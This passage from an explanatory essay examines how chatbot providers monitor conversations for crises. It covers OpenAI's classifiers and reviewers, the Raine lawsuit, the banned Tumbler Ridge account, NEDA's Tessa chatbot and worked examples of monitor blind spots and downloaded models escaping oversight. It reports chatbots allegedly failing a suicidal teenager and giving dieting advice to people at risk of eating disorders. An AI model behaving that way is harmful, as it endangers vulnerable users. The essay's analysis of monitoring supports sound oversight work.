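4. The staff dismiss the flag, ban the user or ask for a deeper investigation. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police.

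OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Since autumn 2025, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may get an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress. Since May 2026, adults have been able to nominate a friend or relative to be notified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT first warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the team is worried, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up, without any of the chat.

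A human review within an hour is fast, but it's too slow for someone having a stroke and may be too slow for someone about to overdose. Only a check that runs before the reply appears can protect these users. For instance, a second model could read each draft reply and, if needed, add advice to call an ambulance. Human review mostly helps later users, because the company can use it to correct the agent.

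A classifier can flag only what it recognises. To find the failures it misses, a company also has to review unflagged conversations, usually a random sample. AI models can do some of this reviewing. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that review millions of conversations, explain what the model did wrong and quote the evidence. Some of the faults they found seemed to be imperceptible to users. Monitoring of triage advice needs to catch such faults, because a man wrongly told to rest won't complain if he believes the advice. But the blog is about unwanted model behaviour in general, so it is weak evidence that the judges would recognise bad medical advice.

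### More than a million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's estimates of how often users show signs of serious trouble:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

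Some people belong in more than one row. In the first row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February. If the share of users showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent were the same as in October, that would be about 1.35 million people each week. Spending five minutes on each person would take 112,500 hours a week, the full-time work of about 2,800 reviewers. OpenAI calls the team that handles its trusted-contact cases small, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

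These estimates could be very inaccurate. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the results significantly. It can count only the crises that its own tools recognise, so it will miss people who hide their plans. It may also count a novelist who is working on a dark chapter.

The company also explains that it can't flag everyone at risk because a system that catches most dangerous conversations will also flag many harmless ones. The same can happen with a test for a rare disease. If the disease affects one person in 10,000 and the test is right 99 per cent of the time for both sick and healthy people, it will flag about 100 healthy people for each sick one.

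### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. His family sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the company's moderation system analysed every message and image he sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. It also alleges that weekly flags rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

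If these figures are right, the existing classifier was good enough to find the danger. A reviewer who looked only at messages scored above 90 per cent would have had 23 chances to notice it, and a rule that counted flags per account would have shown the trend. The family also alleges that the last photograph he uploaded, which showed the means he was about to use, scored zero for self-harm risk. That problem is harder to solve, because anyone who had read the earlier messages would have understood the photograph, but a program that scores each item by itself lacks that context. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its classifier sometimes underestimated the severity of content, so the system failed to block material it should have blocked.

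The complaint also cites documentation in which OpenAI claims up to 99.8 per cent accuracy in detecting self-harm content. Accuracy is a poor measure of detection when such content is rare. If signs of suicidal thoughts appear in 0.05 per cent of messages, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.95 per cent accurate.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its court filing, the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it (Claims Journal, 2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

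Both sides' central facts could be true. If ChatGPT urged him to get help more than 100 times, it was responding to signs of danger each time, which leaves the question of what else should have happened. A counsellor would probably have concluded by the fiftieth time that the advice wasn't working and involved someone else.

There may have been nobody to receive the flags. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress. The family's complaint says that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed textbook warning signs", which suggests that nobody had run one.

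OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and the trusted contact the following May. It is unclear how well the alerts work. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report published that autumn, which found that the alerts had not reached parents as intended. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among the ChatGPT product liability cases in a petition for coordination, and the court has since combined some of them into one proceeding. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

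### A ban eight months before an attack

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. According to DW, the dead included five children and a teacher at the local secondary school. CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that "automated tools and human investigations" had identified her ChatGPT account in June 2025, during a search for people using its models to further violence.

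The software found the account, people at OpenAI investigated it, and the company banned it. OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but did not do so at the time, because it decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral, as Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports.

The ban did little. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the second account only after police had named the attacker. A ban can also make monitoring harder, because the company can no longer see the conversations of someone it had reason to watch. Banning a suicidal user could also be cruel, since it might cut off the only conversation they are having.

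OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports. By late February, OpenAI was saying it had already changed its rules in ways that would have sent the messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). In April, OpenAI described criteria under which a case can qualify for referral to the police even if the user never states a target, a method and a time.

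Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more in one week that September. The New York Times (2026) reports that the survivors believe OpenAI should have notified the police when it closed the account. Because the company decided not to, the police had no chance to investigate. It is uncertain whether notifying them would have prevented the attack, because they would have needed grounds to act eight months in advance.

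### Tessa and the dieting tips

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people at risk of an eating disorder. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried it and got advice on losing weight and counting calories. Such advice can be dangerous for these users. She posted about it on Instagram, and NEDA soon took the chatbot offline.

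Researchers had designed Tessa to give replies that people had written in advance, and tested that version in a trial with 700 women. NPR reported in June 2023 that Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had later added a generative AI feature as part of a system upgrade. NEDA's chief executive said the charity had not been consulted and would not have approved the change. The trial therefore provided little evidence about the product that Maxwell used.

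This fault should have been easy to find in the logs. A chatbot for people at risk of an eating disorder has almost no good reason to recommend cutting calories, so NEDA or Cass could have searched its replies every night for a short list of phrases, without a psychologist or an advanced classifier. Such a list is harder to write for a general agent, because the same advice about calories may be sensible for another user.

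Maxwell also knew enough about eating disorders to recognise bad advice. Someone with an active eating disorder might have followed it, and people who want to lose weight have little reason to report a chatbot that helps them do it. As with medical devices, where most incidents are never reported to the regulator, a user's complaint can reveal a fault but is little guide to how many people it affected.

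### One failure in 2,000 conversations

An invented example shows how much monitoring can add to a test before launch, and what it depends on. Suppose a crisis agent fails in one crisis conversation in 2,000, meaning that its reply could put the user in more danger. If *p* is the failure rate and *n* the number of test conversations, the chance that the test shows at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

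A test of 1,000 conversations has a 39 per cent chance of showing at least one failure. The developer needs about 6,000 test conversations for a 95 per cent chance, and they have to resemble real ones.

Suppose the agent goes live, handles 100,000 crisis conversations a week and fails in about 50 of them. Nobody can read every conversation, so the operator uses a classifier that catches 80 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other conversations. Each week the classifier produces about 1,040 flags, of which 40 are real failures. If staff have time to review 200 flags, they will find about eight of the 50 failures.

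Finding eight failures a week is probably enough to fix the agent. If the failures have a common cause, such as a bad response to users who mention a dead relative, staff could notice it in the first week and then search the logs for more examples. The result is poor for the users, because 42 of the 50 get no follow-up.

The budget sets the limit of 200. Reviewing all 1,040 flags at five minutes each would take 87 hours a week, or two to three full-time staff, and would find all 40 flagged failures. A classifier with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent would also help, because it would produce only about 140 flags and the staff could read them all.

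The classifier will catch far fewer failures if it misreads the same messages as the agent. This could easily happen if both run on the same model. For example, neither might recognise a goodbye phrased as thanks. If the classifier catches only 5 per cent of failures, two or three of about 1,000 flags will be real, and 200 reviews a week will find about one failure every two weeks. If users reported 1 per cent of failures, the operator would find just as many by waiting for complaints.

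| How the operator looks for failures | Failures found per week |
|---|---|
| Reviews 200 flags from a classifier that catches 80% | About 8 |
| Reviews 200 flags from a classifier that catches 5% | 0.5 |
| Waits for users, who report 1% of failures | 0.5 |
| Reviews 200 conversations chosen at random | 0.1 |

The staff might not notice anything wrong. The number of flags would fall only from 1,040 to about 1,000, because nearly all of them are false alarms. Finding so few failures among them would look like good news about the agent.

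The operator could check the classifier by having people read conversations it didn't flag. In 6,000 of these, they would expect to find about three failures if the classifier had the blind spot, and fewer than one if it worked as intended. Reading them would take 500 hours, and the test before launch needed just as many conversations. A cheaper but narrower method is to have clinicians write conversations in which the agent fails and see whether the classifier flags them. A classifier built on another company's model might have different blind spots, but it might also share some, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

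Human reviewers are also less reliable than the example assumes. OpenAI found that clinicians judging ChatGPT's replies in difficult mental health conversations agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Two careful reviewers could disagree about many of the 200 flags. Reviewers should disagree less about clear failures, such as a reply that helps someone plan their death, than about replies that are merely too warm or too brief.

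The blind-spot problem also limits how far a company's own measurements of live traffic can be trusted. OpenAI estimated that the rate of suicide-related replies falling short of its standards had dropped by 65 per cent after it introduced an improved model and other safeguards. Only monitoring can produce this kind of result, because it concerns real users. But if the measuring tools miss the same dangers as the model, the true rate could have fallen by much less.

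In triage, even a good classifier may miss the failure when the user left out the key symptom. To find such failures, the operator would need to know the user's later diagnosis, as in the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model.

### Conversations that a provider can't see

Monitoring also needs access to the conversations, and an AI provider often has only part of that access or none.

Some business customers arrange for the provider to keep no records. A classifier can still score each message as it passes through, and the provider can block a bad reply. But nobody can later check whether a flag was right or see a pattern that develops over weeks, like the one the Raine family alleges.

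A deployer that runs an app on its own servers sends the provider only what the model needs to write the next reply. The provider may not know which requests come from the same person, and it probably has no name or phone number, so it can't alert a parent or a friend. It may not know what the user saw, because the deployer's software can change the reply. The deployer can see all this, but if it is a small clinic, it may have nobody with the time or training to check.

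If a deployer downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the provider cannot see the conversations. In a statement of research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that people can alter downloadable models and use them without oversight. They estimate that these models are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a company could avoid monitoring without giving up much quality. A rule that relied on providers to monitor their traffic would therefore need a separate duty for deployers who host their own models.

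Even complete access to one service gives only a partial view of a person. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had two accounts with the same company. A suicidal student might use a companion app, a general assistant and a charity's chatbot in one night, and each provider would see only part of what is happening.

Finding an undeclared use is easier than finding a bad answer. The provider of the clinic's parking chatbot could count how many messages mention each topic, without judging any medical advice or having staff read the messages. If 3 per cent mention pain, weakness or trouble breathing, the provider has reason to ask the clinic what visitors are using the chatbot for.

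Bengio and colleagues want more research on monitoring that identifies vulnerable users, and clear processes for escalating concerns inside organisations. They also conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. The Tessa case fits this conclusion, because a simple search might have been enough to find the failures, and the Raine case would too if the family's figures are correct.

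### Privacy and false alarms

People tell chatbots things that they have told nobody else, partly because they believe nobody is listening. Companies read those conversations for reasons besides safety. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats could include sensitive personal information. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and real prompts, so some users' words had already reached more people than those users could have expected.

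Monitoring for safety carries the same risk, and the records it needs most are the most sensitive. If users come to expect a stranger to read what they write, some will stop mentioning suicide or move to a downloaded model that nobody monitors. Monitoring could then miss more of the people it is meant to protect, and the drop in flags could be mistaken for an improvement.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what it is about. If a classifier wrongly flags an agent's answer as bad, a reviewer loses five minutes and the user never knows. But wrongly flagging a person as planning suicide or murder may frighten a parent or bring police to the door. A police visit can be dangerous for someone who is confused or distressed, and humiliating for someone who was writing a story. Alerting a parent can also do harm if the parent is the reason for the distress.

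ChatGPT has so many users that even small error rates affect a great many people. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of its 900 million weekly users as suicidal, that would be about nine million people a week. With enough human reviewers, the company can remove most of these false flags before anyone outside it hears of them.

Deciding when to call the police is much harder before an attack than it seems in hindsight from the Tumbler Ridge case, where a lower threshold looks obviously right. Suppose, for illustration, that a company bans 1,000 people a year for violent conversations and that two of them would go on to attack someone. Referring all 1,000 would give the police a chance to stop both, but it would also mean investigating 998 people who would have hurt nobody. Many people would accept that to prevent a school shooting, but they might not if the company banned 100,000 people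 and the number of attackers stayed at two. OpenAI has said that its new rules would have caught this attacker, but that doesn't show how many other people it would refer to the police under those rules. Lawsuits over missed warnings also give the company a reason to refer too many.

Asking for consent in advance avoids some of this. The user chooses a trusted contact, who agrees to the role and gets no transcript, so a mistaken alert will usually lead to little more than an awkward phone call. But the scheme protects only people who sign up and have somebody to nominate. Those who have nobody are likely to include some of the loneliest users, who may also rely on the chatbot most.

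Weaker evidence can justify milder responses. If a flag only moves the conversation to a more careful model, or leads the agent to ask directly whether the user is thinking of suicide, a mistake does little harm. OpenAI now uses short safety summaries to carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones, which might have given context to a photograph like Raine's. In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A wrong summary could lead ChatGPT to treat someone as suicidal in later conversations about something else, and the user might never find out why.
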